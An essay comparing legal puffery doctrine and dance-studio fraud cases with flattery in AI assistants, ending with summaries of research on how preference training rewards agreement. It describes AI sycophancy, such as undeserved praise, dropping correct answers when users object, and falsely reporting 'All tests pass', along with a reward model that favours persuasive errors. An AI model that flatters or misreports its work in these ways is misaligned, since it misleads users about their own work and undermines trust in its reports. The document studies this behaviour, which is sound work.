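# Puffery, enthusiasm and sycophancy in what AI models say

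## Puffery in law and its counterparts in chatbot answers

Puffery is vague or plainly exaggerated praise by a seller, such as "the best coffee in the world". Courts do not treat it as a statement of fact. Lawyers call it non-actionable, meaning that a customer who finds the coffee ordinary cannot sue over it. The usual justification is that sensible buyers expect sellers to exaggerate and so give the praise less weight.

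AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also give a lot of praise, and they often use a warm, approving tone when they answer questions, edit drafts, recommend products and carry out tasks such as programming. Whether that tone deserves the tolerance that courts give sellers depends on whether the assumptions behind the legal rule hold for chatbots and their users.

Consider four sentences that a chatbot might produce: "Great question!", "This is a brilliant essay", "This phone is superb" and "All tests pass".

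In most conversations, "Great question!" is enthusiasm, meaning a warm or upbeat tone that makes no claim about the quality of anything. The words literally rate the question, but few people hear them that way. But a doctoral student who has just asked whether her research question is worth three years of work has some reason to take the phrase as a judgment of her project.

"This is a brilliant essay" makes a claim about quality. If the essay is average, the sentence is sycophantic praise, or flattery for short. Flattery is praising a user or the user's work more than the work and the context warrant. It is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them. Another is abandoning a correct answer because the user objected.

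"This phone is superb" comes closest to classic puffery, especially when it comes from a shop's own chatbot. "All tests pass", at the end of a programming job, is a factual claim about the automatic checks that programmers run on software. If some tests failed, or the assistant never ran them, the sentence is overclaiming, which means stating more than the evidence supports about a product, a result or the speaker's own work. "Superb" can also become overclaiming once the conversation gives the word a definite meaning. One of the most quoted American cases on puffery depended on that kind of change.

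### Pizza Hut v. Papa John's

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, decided *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* in 2000, in an opinion by Judge Jolly. In May 1995 the pizza chain Papa John's had adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Two years later its larger rival, Pizza Hut, launched a campaign from the deck of a Second World War aircraft carrier, where its president declared war on "skimpy, low quality pizza". In its advertisements, Pizza Hut dared anyone to find a better pizza than its own.

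Papa John's responded to the dare with taste tests and then a series of ads about particular ingredients. In the sauce ads, the company contrasted its "fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes" with its competitors' remanufactured tomato paste. In the dough ads, it said it used filtered water while the "biggest chain" used "whatever comes out of the tap", and that it gave its yeast several days to work while others used frozen or same-day dough. The slogan came at or near the end of each ad.

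Pizza Hut sued Papa John's in 1998 under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets businesses sue each other for false advertising. The jury found Papa John's slogan and its sauce and dough claims false or misleading. It cleared the taste-test ads and found two of Pizza Hut's own three challenged commercials misleading too. The trial judge reasoned that the slogan had been ordinary puffery until May 1997 and that later advertising had "tainted" it. He permanently barred Papa John's from using "better" to describe its pizza or ingredients, and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for corrective advertising.

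The appeal court reversed in September 2000. Jolly explained that a plaintiff has to prove five things: a false or misleading statement of fact about a product; actual or potential deception of a substantial segment of customers; materiality, meaning that the deception is likely to influence what people buy; interstate commerce; and injury to the plaintiff. Puffery does not meet the first requirement because it is not a statement of fact. The court described two forms of puffery. One is a boast so exaggerated that a reasonable buyer would not be justified in relying on it. The other is a general claim to be better than comparable products that is so vague a buyer can take it only as the seller's opinion.

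The law excuses wild boasts because listeners can tell that nobody could mean them, and vague claims because nobody could test them. A chatbot's mild compliment, such as "this is a strong draft", is a vague claim, and readers can't tell from its wording that they should discount it.

The court considered the slogan puffery on its own because nobody can quantify "better", especially in matters of taste. Pizza Hut itself used the line "The Best Pizza Under One Roof". At the end of an ad about sauce or dough, however, the slogan took on a more definite meaning, that Papa John's pizza was better because of fresh-pack tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water. Pizza Hut disputed only the relevance of these details, and the court agreed that the jury had enough evidence to side with Pizza Hut. Once on the pizza, the two companies' sauces were essentially identical in consistency and water content.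 Tasters said they preferred fresh dough but could not tell it from frozen, and the filtered water made no measurable difference.

Papa John's won even though it had misled people with true statements. When a statement is literally false, the court presumes that it misled consumers. When it is true but misleading, the plaintiff must bring evidence of its effect on them, and Pizza Hut's evidence was weak. The trial judge had excluded one survey, and two others concerned the taste-test ads, which the jury had cleared. In Papa John's own tracking study, 48% of respondents believed that the chain had better ingredients than other national chains, but the study could not separate the effect of the ads from the effect of eating the pizza. Evidence that executives had wanted people to believe the ingredients were better did not help either. The jury never considered materiality, because the trial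 judge had refused Papa John's request to put that question to the jurors.

The opinion also bears on how far the effect of a misleading context extends. Of the 278 ads in the case, at most 31 were about sauce or dough. The court found no evidence that customers who had seen those 31 connected the ads' message to the slogan on a napkin or a pizza box.

### The bezoar and the vacuum cleaner

Histories of the doctrine often start with *Chandelor v. Lopus*, an English case of 1603. A buyer paid £100 for what the seller affirmed was a bezoar, a stony mass from an animal's gut that people believed had healing powers. It wasn't one, but the buyer lost because he had alleged neither that the seller guaranteed the stone nor that the seller knew it was false. Courts at the time left buyers to look after themselves. By modern standards, "this is a bezoar" is a factual claim rather than puffery, because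 an expert can check it.

That attitude made some sense in a market where people met face to face. *Legal Tolerance toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense* (Browne, Hale and Cosgrove, 2012) traces the defence to courts that assumed the buyer could inspect the goods and so didn't need to believe the seller. American judges kept the defence but dropped that assumption, relying instead on the idea that buyers already distrust sellers' claims. In 1853 the highest court of Massachusetts wrote that the whole world knew to distrust sellers' statements of value, and it did not require proof that the buyer had been able to inspect what was sold. Oliver Wendell Holmes later held that the rule applied even to distant property that the buyer never saw.

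Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known defence of that newer rule in the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). Vulcan had agreed to pay $75,000 for a vacuum-cleaner business, including its tools, patents and finished machines, but the machines turned out to be close to worthless. The seller's agents had praised the machines in general terms and had also said that nobody had ever tried to sell them.

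Hand began by attacking the distinction between fact and opinion, on which lawyers usually relied. "An opinion is a fact", he wrote, because people who voice an opinion assert that they hold it. A rule that excuses insincere opinions therefore excuses false statements of fact. He still excused sellers' praise, because it is talk that "no sensible man takes seriously", and a buyer who does take it seriously is to blame for his own loss. Neither party believes the praise, and each knows that the other does not. Hand compared it to the claims of campaign managers before an election, which serve mainly to prevent the suspicion that silence would arouse. He conceded that the praise makes the buyer more compliant, though in a subtler way than by being believed.

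The remark about silence applies fairly well to chatbots. Once an assistant opens every reply with a compliment, users may start to read a reply without one as criticism.

Hand also limited the rule. It applied because this buyer was taking over a business and had ample opportunity to test the machines, which put the parties "upon an equality". The answer might differ between a manufacturer and an ordinary customer, just as a chemist's opinion about a compound deserves different treatment when given to a layman than when given to another chemist. The rule also did not cover the statement that the cleaners had never been on the market. Several of the seller's western agents had stocked them and tried to sell them but failed, mostly because the local water pressure was too low to create the vacuum. Hand thought the matter fit for a jury because a buyer might well have declined to buy after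 learning this.

### What regulators tolerate

Public agencies, like competitors' lawsuits, are a check on advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, explained its approach in an October 1983 letter to a congressional committee, now usually called the Deception Statement. The FTC (1983) set three conditions for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, it must be judged from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does about a product.

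Puffery fails the middle condition. The agency said it would generally not pursue "obviously exaggerated or puffing representations," because ordinary consumers do not take them seriously. As an example of exaggeration it had pursued, it cited a company that advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The agency had replied that, amid the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would make people more likely to believe that this antenna outperformed the rest.

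Courts and agencies judge a statement by how a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary sensible person, would understand it. For a chatbot, the wider term "reasonable recipient" fits better, since the user is often buying nothing. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. Terminally ill people, for example, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures, while doctors bring professional knowledge to a drug advertisement. The agency can act even if a claim would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It does not protect against every misreading, and gives the example of the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

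Opinions are not automatically exempt either. An opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or grounds, or if the recipient reasonably takes it to imply a fact. The agency generally treats expert opinion as a representation of fact. It is hard to say whether a chatbot can honestly hold an opinion, but the tests about qualifications, grounds and implied facts apply without answering that question.

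According to the letter, the agency hesitates to bring a case over a product that is inexpensive, easy to judge and often bought, because a seller who disappoints customers loses their repeat business. That description fits pizza but not advice on a business plan, where an unfounded compliment may take a year to come to light. The letter also says that a claim can be material even if it doesn't bear on the decision to buy. It cites the agency's complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which concerned people who already owned the car. The agency also presumes that express claims are material, so an advertiser facing it starts from a weaker position than Papa John's did against Pizza Hut.

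The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices towards consumers, but Article 5(3) allows advertisers to exaggerate or say things they do not mean literally. If a trader could foresee that a practice would sway only a vulnerable group, the same paragraph requires authorities to judge it from that group's viewpoint. The listed grounds of vulnerability include credulity, whereas Judge Learned Hand would have left credulous buyers to bear the loss.

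All US federal courts accept the puffery defence, but Pruitt and Abernathy (2022), in *A Circuit-By-Circuit Review Of The False Ad Puffery Defense*, found no uniform definition of puffery among them. In one of their examples, courts disagreed about a dog food advertised as "biologically appropriate". A federal appeal court regarded the phrase as vague opinion, but a federal trial court in Illinois thought a reasonable buyer could take it as a testable claim about nutrition and could infer that the food held no dangerous contaminants. Adverbs can matter too. A California court thought people were less likely to rely on "unbelievably nutritious" than on "nutritious" alone.

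### Four questions to put to a chatbot's praise

The decisions above turn on a handful of considerations that apply to any praise, whoever or whatever produces it:

1. Can anyone check the statement?
2. Would this recipient discount it?
3. Does it affect a decision?
4. What is the speaker's role?

Anyone can check "All tests pass" in a minute by running the tests, so the claim can't be excused as vague talk. Whether "superb" can be checked depends on the context. If the chatbot says the phone is superb because its battery lasts two days, the word takes on a specific meaning, as "better" did in the dough ads. "Brilliant" is harder to classify. No instrument measures it, but a teacher can compare the essay with thirty others and judge whether the word is absurd.

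How much people discount exaggerated praise varies from person to person. Vulcan's buyers were businessmen who had the machine in front of them and time to test it. A chatbot may give the same compliment to a novelist with ten published books and a teenager with a first short story, but only the novelist has years of reviews to weigh it against.

Pizza Hut lost on the question of whether the statement affected decisions. A misleading statement does little harm if it changes nobody's conduct, and "Great question!" will seldom change anything. But praise for a draft can determine whether the writer revises it, submits it or shows it to someone else first. Few of those decisions involve a purchase, so the Deception Statement's broader notion of materiality suits chatbots better than the Lanham Act's.

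Hand's chemist is the main example of how the speaker's role matters, and some courts have made his point part of the test. Pruitt and Abernathy report that the Tenth Circuit treats the expertise of speaker and listener as a critical factor in deciding whether a statement is puffery. A buyer expects a salesman to praise the goods, but is more likely to believe the same praise from someone who appears to know more and to have no stake in the sale.

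A sentence may be impossible to check and still change what someone does. The main scholarly criticism of the puffery doctrine starts from this point.

### Do buyers really ignore it?

In *On Puffery*, the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet argued that the puffery doctrine is supposedly about which claims consumers ignore but is really about which claims courts ignore. Judges declare that no reasonable buyer relies on a boast, without requiring or allowing evidence. They consider evidence for other advertising claims, and she says almost any court would grant relief if a quarter of consumers were deceived.

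In a dispute over the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta", a competitor produced surveys in which people took the slogan to mean that the pasta was a national brand or the country's best seller, and neither was true. Browne and colleagues recount that the court set the surveys aside, looked up "favorite" in a dictionary, and concluded that the slogan was neither specific nor measurable. The judges feared that liability based on survey answers would be unpredictable and would discourage commercial speech.

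Tushnet also pointed to evidence that puffery sells. In 1977 the FTC ordered C&H Sugar to stop calling its sugar superior to other granulated sugars unless it could substantiate the claim. In 1995 the company asked for relief because it could not run lines like "C&H tastes best", while its rivals could make such claims for their own brands. The agency agreed. If a company needs puffery to compete, puffery must influence its customers. The case is evidence of what a firm and its regulator believed, not a measurement of buyers' behaviour, but it fits Hand's concession that praise softens a buyer without convincing him.

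Her treatment of vagueness is the part of her argument most useful for understanding chatbots. Vague words can leave people with specific beliefs, though courts tend to assume that such words convey nothing definite. When the FTC studied how people understood general environmental claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% took them to mean that the product contained recycled materials, 53% that it was biodegradable and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. "Brilliant" could well have the same effect. One student might think it means the work deserves a top mark, another might think the work is ready to publish, and a third might take it as mere politeness.

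Tushnet drew a related lesson from two lawsuits over television sets. In one, the court treated Mitsubishi's "1080p" label, a technical standard for picture resolution, as puffery because ordinary buyers did not know what it meant. In a similar case against Sony, another court declined to do so. Tushnet sided with the second court, since people can rely on a specification without understanding it, just as patients can rely on medicine without knowing how it works. Likewise, a user who cannot read code cannot judge the claim "All tests pass" but may rely on it entirely.

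She proposes keeping the doctrine but changing its basis, so that a court would call a claim puffery when it has no manageable way to establish whether the claim is true. Exaggeration would no longer be a defence in itself. If an insurer promised to save customers a million dollars, the court would ask whether many of them took this to mean large savings, and whether that message was false. A finding of puffery would then reflect the limits of what courts can establish and would be little evidence of how buyers understood the claim. A judge's refusal to rule on the word "brilliant" would therefore not show that a chatbot's praise is harmless.

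The policy case for the exemption has weaknesses. Its defenders say the law must leave sellers some room. The Fifth Circuit, in an earlier decision that Jolly quoted with approval, warned that the advertising industry would have to shut down if every boast counted as a statement of fact. Hand, borrowing from Holmes, thought it worth tolerating some dishonesty so that haggling would not later turn into guarantees. Browne and colleagues reply that contract law presumes transparency between the parties and that the puffery defence reduces it. They also notice a perverse incentive. A company with no evidence for the detergent claim "Compare with your detergent ... Whiter is not possible" could have kept the defence, but Procter & Gamble had studies behind the claim, so it had to give up the defence and litigate over its evidence.

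The arguments about litigation costs and commercial speech may hold for advertising, but they have little bearing on how a chatbot should answer, because a developer can reduce flattery without any court ruling on what words like "brilliant" mean.

### Where a chatbot differs from a seller

Chatbots differ from sellers in several ways, most obviously in what they praise. Papa John's praised its own pizza and Simmons its own vacuum cleaners, whereas a chatbot often praises the user's question, draft, plan or decision to leave a job. Buyers are generally suspicious of goods and sellers, but they have less practice doubting good news about themselves and more reason to want it to be true.

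Advertising is also public. Pizza Hut could collect 278 ads, commission surveys about them and pay for a three-week trial, and it had reason to because it had lost customers to them. No competitor sees a compliment in a private chat. Millions of users may receive similar compliments in slightly different words, and no single user can see the pattern.

Buyers know that a salesman praises his phones to sell them, but most users never see the training that makes a chatbot ready to praise. In pretraining, developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents, including advertising copy and polite correspondence. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. In preference training, which comes next, developers adjust the model towards answers that people, or a model of people,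 rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Because people cannot score every answer that training requires, developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers automatically. They then train the assistant towards high-scoring answers. If the raters even slightly preferred compliments, the reward model can pick up that preference, and training can produce more compliments whether or not the user's work deserves them.

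People consult a chatbot as they would a knowledgeable friend or an editor, so they are closer to Hand's layman dealing with a chemist than to his buyer who can test a vacuum cleaner. American courts have long held that a speaker's superior knowledge can turn an opinion into something like a statement of fact. The rules on endorsements, which Tushnet discusses, rest on a similar concern. The FTC requires a paid endorser to disclose the payment even when she says only that a hair colour looks fabulous on her, because people weigh an opinion differently when they know someone paid for it.

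Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, were early to apply this idea to AI. They suggested that the FTC can ignore a line like "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers easily recognise puffery in an advertisement. The same line from a personal and trusted AI assistant might need different regulation. They imagined a user asking a chatbot companion what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that had paid for the mention.

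The paper gave this as a warning and contains no experiment on puffery. Burtell and Woodside also listed reasons why people might resist a machine's persuasion, including distrust of new technology and of the companies behind it, but noted that some people may trust machines more than humans. Researchers published an experiment in *Science* in 2026 that tested whether users discount a chatbot's flattery. The warning concerned products, whereas a user who asks about an essay is asking for a judgement and gets "brilliant" as the answer.

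## A dance studio's praise of its pupil: Vokes v. Arthur Murray

Sellers sometimes praise the customer instead of the goods. A Florida dance school praised its pupil Audrey Vokes this way in the early 1960s, and she later sued. American law students still read the Florida District Court of Appeal's 1968 decision in *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc.*

Vokes was a 51-year-old widow without family who hoped to become "an accomplished dancer" and find a new interest in life. In February 1961 an acquaintance got her to go to a dance party at J. P. Davenport's Arthur Murray franchise in Clearwater. Davenport praised her grace and poise, told her she had a future as an excellent dancer and sold her eight half-hour lessons for $14.50. In less than sixteen months the studio sold her fourteen courses, 2,302 hours in all, for $31,090.45. Threedy (2010) calculated in *Dancing Around Gender*, a study of the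 lawsuits against Arthur Murray studios, that a pupil taking three hours a week would need about fourteen and a half years to use that many hours.

Staff kept complimenting Vokes from sale to sale. They assured her that she was "rapidly improving and developing in her dancing skill" and that more lessons would make her a beautiful dancer, able to dance with the most accomplished partners. They sold her 545 hours towards a Bronze Medal, then 926 towards a Silver Medal for $12,501.35. She bought another 347 hours towards the Gold Medal when she still had 1,100 unused. Later, with more than 1,200 hours unused, she bought 175 more to qualify for a trip to Mexico.

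The studio also gave her "dance aptitude tests". According to her complaint, which Threedy tracked down, Davenport took her to St. Petersburg for one, where an "outside expert" advised that she needed 545 hours to reach the Bronze Standard. People usually guard against flattery by getting a second opinion, but here the seller supplied it. The enrolment form promised in heavy black print that nobody would learn she was taking lessons. That may have comforted shy beginners, but it also made a friend less likely to tell her the truth.

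Vokes alleged that she had no aptitude for dancing, had not improved and had trouble hearing the beat. She said the studio knew all this and hid it from her to sell more hours. She asked the court to cancel the contracts and return the money for lessons she had not received.

The trial judge dismissed her fourth amended complaint because he thought it described nothing the law could remedy. On appeal, the studio argued that only a misrepresentation of fact can undo a contract, and that its compliments were opinion or "trade puffing". At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a remedy. Judge Pierce and two colleagues held that Vokes was "entitled to her day in Court" and reversed the dismissal.

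The judges did not find fraud. Nobody had yet tested the evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish that the studio lied or that Vokes danced badly. This is easy to forget when reading Pierce, who wrote of a "barrage of flattery, false praise, excessive compliments, and panegyric encomiums" and joked that there was no spring in Vokes's life or in her feet. But he wrote that the studio had gone beyond legally permissible puffing "if what plaintiff alleged in her complaint was true".

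### When an opinion counts as a fact

Pierce accepted the general rule that a misrepresentation must concern fact, and then listed situations in which the rule does not apply:

- One party is a fiduciary, meaning someone who must put the other's interests first, as a trustee must.
- The speaker has used some trick.
- The parties are not dealing at arm's length, as independent people who each look after themselves.
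- The listener does not have an equal opportunity to find out the truth.

He also quoted a 1961 Florida decision, *Ramel v. Chasebrook Construction Company*, which allows a court to treat a statement by someone with superior knowledge as a statement of fact, even if the same words would be opinion between equals.

The Florida District Court of Appeal relied mainly on the studio's superior knowledge. The court thought it reasonable to suppose that dance teachers knew whether Vokes had potential and whether she was getting better. It did not decide whether the studio was her fiduciary.

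In *Vulcan Metals*, Judge Learned Hand had excused praise of vacuum cleaners because the buyer could test them. A beginner can't test her own dancing in the same way, because judging it takes the skill she is paying to learn. A new programmer who asks a chatbot whether her code is well designed has the same problem. The studio's compliments were also more specific than "Better Pizza", because a teacher who says that a pupil is rapidly improving is comparing dancing he has watched this month with dancing he watched last month.

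Tushnet put the principle more generally in a 2019 blog post, *lawyers solicitation of litigation against timeshare company could violate lanham act*. She wrote that a statement that would be opinion from an ordinary person can be a disprovable claim of fact when an expert makes it. The post concerned a federal case in Florida in which a timeshare company sued over law firms' suggestions that its customers could escape their financial obligations.

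Lawyers quote Pierce's second ground less often, but it applies well to chatbots. He reasoned that even someone with no duty to disclose anything must tell the whole truth once he chooses to speak. If the teachers had done that, Pierce thought, Vokes would have known how slow and awkward her progress was. The principle covers praise that is accurate but selective. If a chatbot praises the clear opening of a grant application but doesn't mention that the applicant is too old for the grant, every sentence may be true, but the applicant is still misled about their chances.

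### The Iowa verdict

Vokes's appeal tested only her allegations, but a very similar dispute had gone to a jury three years earlier. In *Syester v. Banta* (1965), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a fraud verdict against the owners of the Arthur Murray studio in Des Moines. Agnes Syester, a widow who worked as a "coffee girl" in a cafeteria, had bought 4,057 hours of lessons. She had paid more than $29,000 after refunds and credits, according to the studio's figures.

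The evidence included a 22-page sales manual, "Eight Good Rules For Interviewing". It instructed teachers to tell prospects that their dance experience, or their lack of it, was an advantage. Teachers were also to tell the prospect that he had scored "Excellent" for rhythm, natural ability and animation. One rule was meant to stop him from consulting his banker, lawyer, wife or friend. The private rooms had microphones so that the manager could listen and correct a teacher's sales technique without the pupil noticing.

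Praise of this kind carries no information about the dancer, because every dancer gets it. A chatbot's praise has the same defect when it calls nearly every draft strong. Medals can be uninformative too. Syester received bronze, silver and gold within a year, although the manager testified that bronze alone takes two to four years. Her instructor, Mr. Carey, said that none of his students had failed to qualify for a medal.

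Carey was also the main witness to the studio's methods. The studio had dismissed him and he was openly hostile to it, so the jury had to decide how far to believe him. He testified that after Syester hired a lawyer in 1961, the studio took him back on the understanding that he would get her to drop the case. He visited her at the cafeteria, told her that she was a good dancer who could still reach a professional standard, and reminded her of their waltzes. She dropped the case, which shows that praise can be material, but sued again two years later.

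The studio argued that it had only been puffing. The Supreme Court of Iowa replied that whether a statement is opinion or fact depends on the circumstances and is a question the jury ordinarily decides. Syester had to show by "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence" that the studio made false statements on material matters, knew they were false and intended to deceive her, and that she relied on them and lost money as a result. The jury awarded her $14,300 for her losses and $40,000 in punitive damages.

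### Later cases

In *Santos v. Bogh* (1974), the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a Fort Lauderdale dance studio and its employee had used fraud to sell a widow $36,000 worth of lessons. The studio's vice-president had also talked her into paying $22,000 for a dance studio of her own, in which he became a partner without investing anything. Threedy lists statutes on dance-lesson contracts in New York (1964), California (1969), Illinois (1982) and Florida (1992), and thinks they made many lawsuits unnecessary.

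The superior-knowledge exception also applies outside dancing. In *Mejia v. Jurich* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal revived a suit by home buyers who said a saleswoman had promised them that prices would never fall and that the developer would remove some railway tracks. The trial court had dismissed the claims as puffing. The appeal judges stated the exception more exactly than Pierce had. They required the plaintiff to show both that the speaker had superior knowledge of the subject and that the speaker's information revealed, or should have revealed, that the statement was untrue.

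Courts have been more lenient about sellers' praise of their own services. In *MDVIP, Inc. v. Beber* (2017), the Florida District Court of Appeal considered a company that charged patients $1,500 a year for easier access to doctors and promised "exceptional doctors, exceptional care, and exceptional results". One patient, Joan Beber, lost a leg after her doctor's practice failed to diagnose the cause of her pain. A jury awarded about $7.5 million on the claims of fraud and misleading advertising, but the appeal court threw out that part of the verdict. It classed "exceptional", "finest" and "best" as puffery, even though Beber's husband had testified that the couple joined because of the offer of exceptional doctors. The claims based on the company's more factual statements also failed, because the plaintiff had not proved that the company knew the statements were false.

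MDVIP surely knew more about its doctors than its patients did, yet the court did not apply the superior-knowledge exception to its slogans. The most likely reason the outcome differed from Vokes is that MDVIP made a general promise about its own network to anyone who might join, whereas Davenport's staff assessed one woman's dancing after watching her. If so, a chatbot's "this is a brilliant essay" is closer to the praise from Davenport's staff, because it too purports to assess one person's work after examining it, while a shop chatbot's "this phone is superb" is closer to MDVIP's slogans. Florida judges still protect that kind of sales talk. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) relied on a federal decision that had treated claims that a timeshare was desirable and reasonably priced as mere opinion or puffery.

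### What a user shares with Vokes

A chatbot user is often more like Vokes than like a pizza customer. The assistant that praises her essay can also correct its grammar, summarise the books it cites and explain where the argument departs from them. She therefore has good reason to think it can tell a strong essay from an average one, which she may be unable to do herself. The conversation is also private, so nobody else is there to question the praise.

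The Florida cases require more than apparent expertise, however. Under *Mejia*, the speaker must actually know more than the listener and must have had the facts that showed the statement to be false. An assistant given the whole essay does have the facts, but how well it can judge them varies by task. If it is a poor judge of poetry, its praise of a poem is an uninformed opinion, and the superior-knowledge exception fits badly. The poet is no better off, since she relied on competence the assistant lacked. The FTC's rule against misrepresenting the grounds for an opinion fits that situation better than *Vokes* does.

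Threedy points out that a plaintiff who complains of misrepresentation must have been justified in believing it. Judges in the dance cases therefore tended to explain a woman's belief by describing her as lonely and gullible, while a California court mocked a male pupil, Frank Porter, as a speculator in "dancing lesson futures". Threedy would prefer a defence that depends on the seller's overreaching and does not require the buyer to prove she deserves protection. In *Confronting Vokes*, Mark Kelman of Stanford likewise asks whether more protection for vulnerable women helps or hurts women in general. Threedy's approach would also suit flattery by chatbots, because a user doesn't have to be lonely or foolish to believe praise of her work from a source that is usually right about other things.

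Some of the women may have knowingly paid for the company of attractive young men, as Threedy suggests, much as men had long paid for female company. Syester admitted that she had fun at the weekly dances, and the Iowa judges acknowledged that the jury might have deducted something for her enjoyment. Users can likewise enjoy a model's compliments. It becomes a problem when they also treat a compliment as an assessment, as Syester did when she paid for a course in professional-level dancing at the age of 68.

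### Where the comparison weakens

Davenport was selling something each time. Pierce inferred from the complaint that the praise came at least as much from the urge to "ring the cash register" as from any honest appraisal. A chatbot's compliment is seldom part of a sale. The company may gain if pleasant answers keep people subscribing, but any one compliment is only loosely connected to that gain. A court would also have less to undo. Vokes could ask a court to cancel her contracts with the studio that praised her, but if a novelist orders a thousand printed copies because a chatbot praised his manuscript, his contract is with a printer who had no part in the praise.

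Even when there is a sale, the company behind the speaker may escape liability. In *Goldberg v. Casanave* (1987), the Florida District Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a woman who had bought over $100,000 of lessons from a Fred Astaire studio. The studio was bankrupt and the owner who sold her the lessons had disappeared, so she sued companies on the franchisor's side. She lost because the owners were independent contractors and had used false records to hide their sales from those companies. An AI developer whose model runs inside another firm's app might hope for similar treatment, but its training strongly shapes what the model says, whereas a franchisor does not choose the salesman's words.

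Most chatbots also display a standing notice that their answers may be wrong. Whatever its legal force, the notice is a weak warning about flattery, because it leads users to expect random mistakes, such as a wrong date, and not that mistakes about their own work will mostly be in their favour.

The dance studio cases differ most from AI praise on intent. Vokes alleged that the studio knew the truth, Syester had to prove it, and Beber's side lost because it lacked such proof. No employee of an AI company reads a user's essay before the model praises it, and whether a model can know or intend anything is disputed. A court could instead ask what the company knew about its model's tendencies. The Iowa case offers some support for that approach, since the studio had written its compliments in a manual before it met the pupil. A developer's closest equivalent to the manual is preference training,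 which can make compliments more common even if nobody decided to deceive.

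## What raters reward: the 2023 Anthropic study and how training amplifies it

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave the first detailed account of how preference training can encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, measured sycophancy in five assistants and then looked for its cause in the ratings.

### Four tests on five assistants

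The study tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since superseded. One test measured something close to flattery. Sharma and colleagues asked the assistants to comment on solutions to maths problems, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an extra sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem", and had GPT-4 judge which comments were more positive. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. For example, Claude 2 called a paragraph about why the sun looks white from space "a strong scientific argument" for a user who liked it, but told a user who disliked it that the argument "rests on a flawed premise".

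The other tests measured agreement rather than praise. When a user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2. If the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although each could name the right poet when asked.

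The researchers changed only what the user said, so these tests show that a user's stated view alters the answer, but not how the assistants came to behave this way. Like these tests, most later research measures agreement, so its results apply only indirectly to praise.

### What predicts a rater's choice

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, optimism and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

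With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply by up to about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a reply.

This part of the study is correlational because the researchers did not make replies more agreeable while keeping the rest fixed. Agreeable replies may have been better in some way that none of the features captured. The researchers tested for this by dropping features one at a time, and agreement stayed near the top.

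Another difficulty is that users are often right, and raters should then prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They graded replies in three collections of human ratings, including the Anthropic one. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

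Much of the raters' preference for validation appeared where the user had a valid point. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Whether raters prefer undeserved agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

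The results on users' claims about their own actions and work are the most relevant to flattery. Raters in the Anthropic data favoured validation by 15.1 points when the claim was valid and by 8.6 points when nobody could verify it. For unverifiable claims, Chatbot Arena voters also favoured validation, by 7.9 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 1.5. Puffery law is also most tolerant of claims that can't be checked.

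Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a model is trained on a dataset full of deserved agreement, it may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, without learning when agreeing with users is warranted.

### A persuasive error against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a well-written sycophantic answer could beat a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them by difficulty, from "climate change is a hoax" to the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. For each, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against two corrections, one a single line such as "I don't think that's right" and the other an explanation of the mistake. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, they told a model to deceive, generated 4,096 versions of each reply and kept the one that a reward model scored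 highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the one-line correction 95% of the time. This preference reflects length and effort as much as flattery, since the sycophantic reply was a well-argued paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

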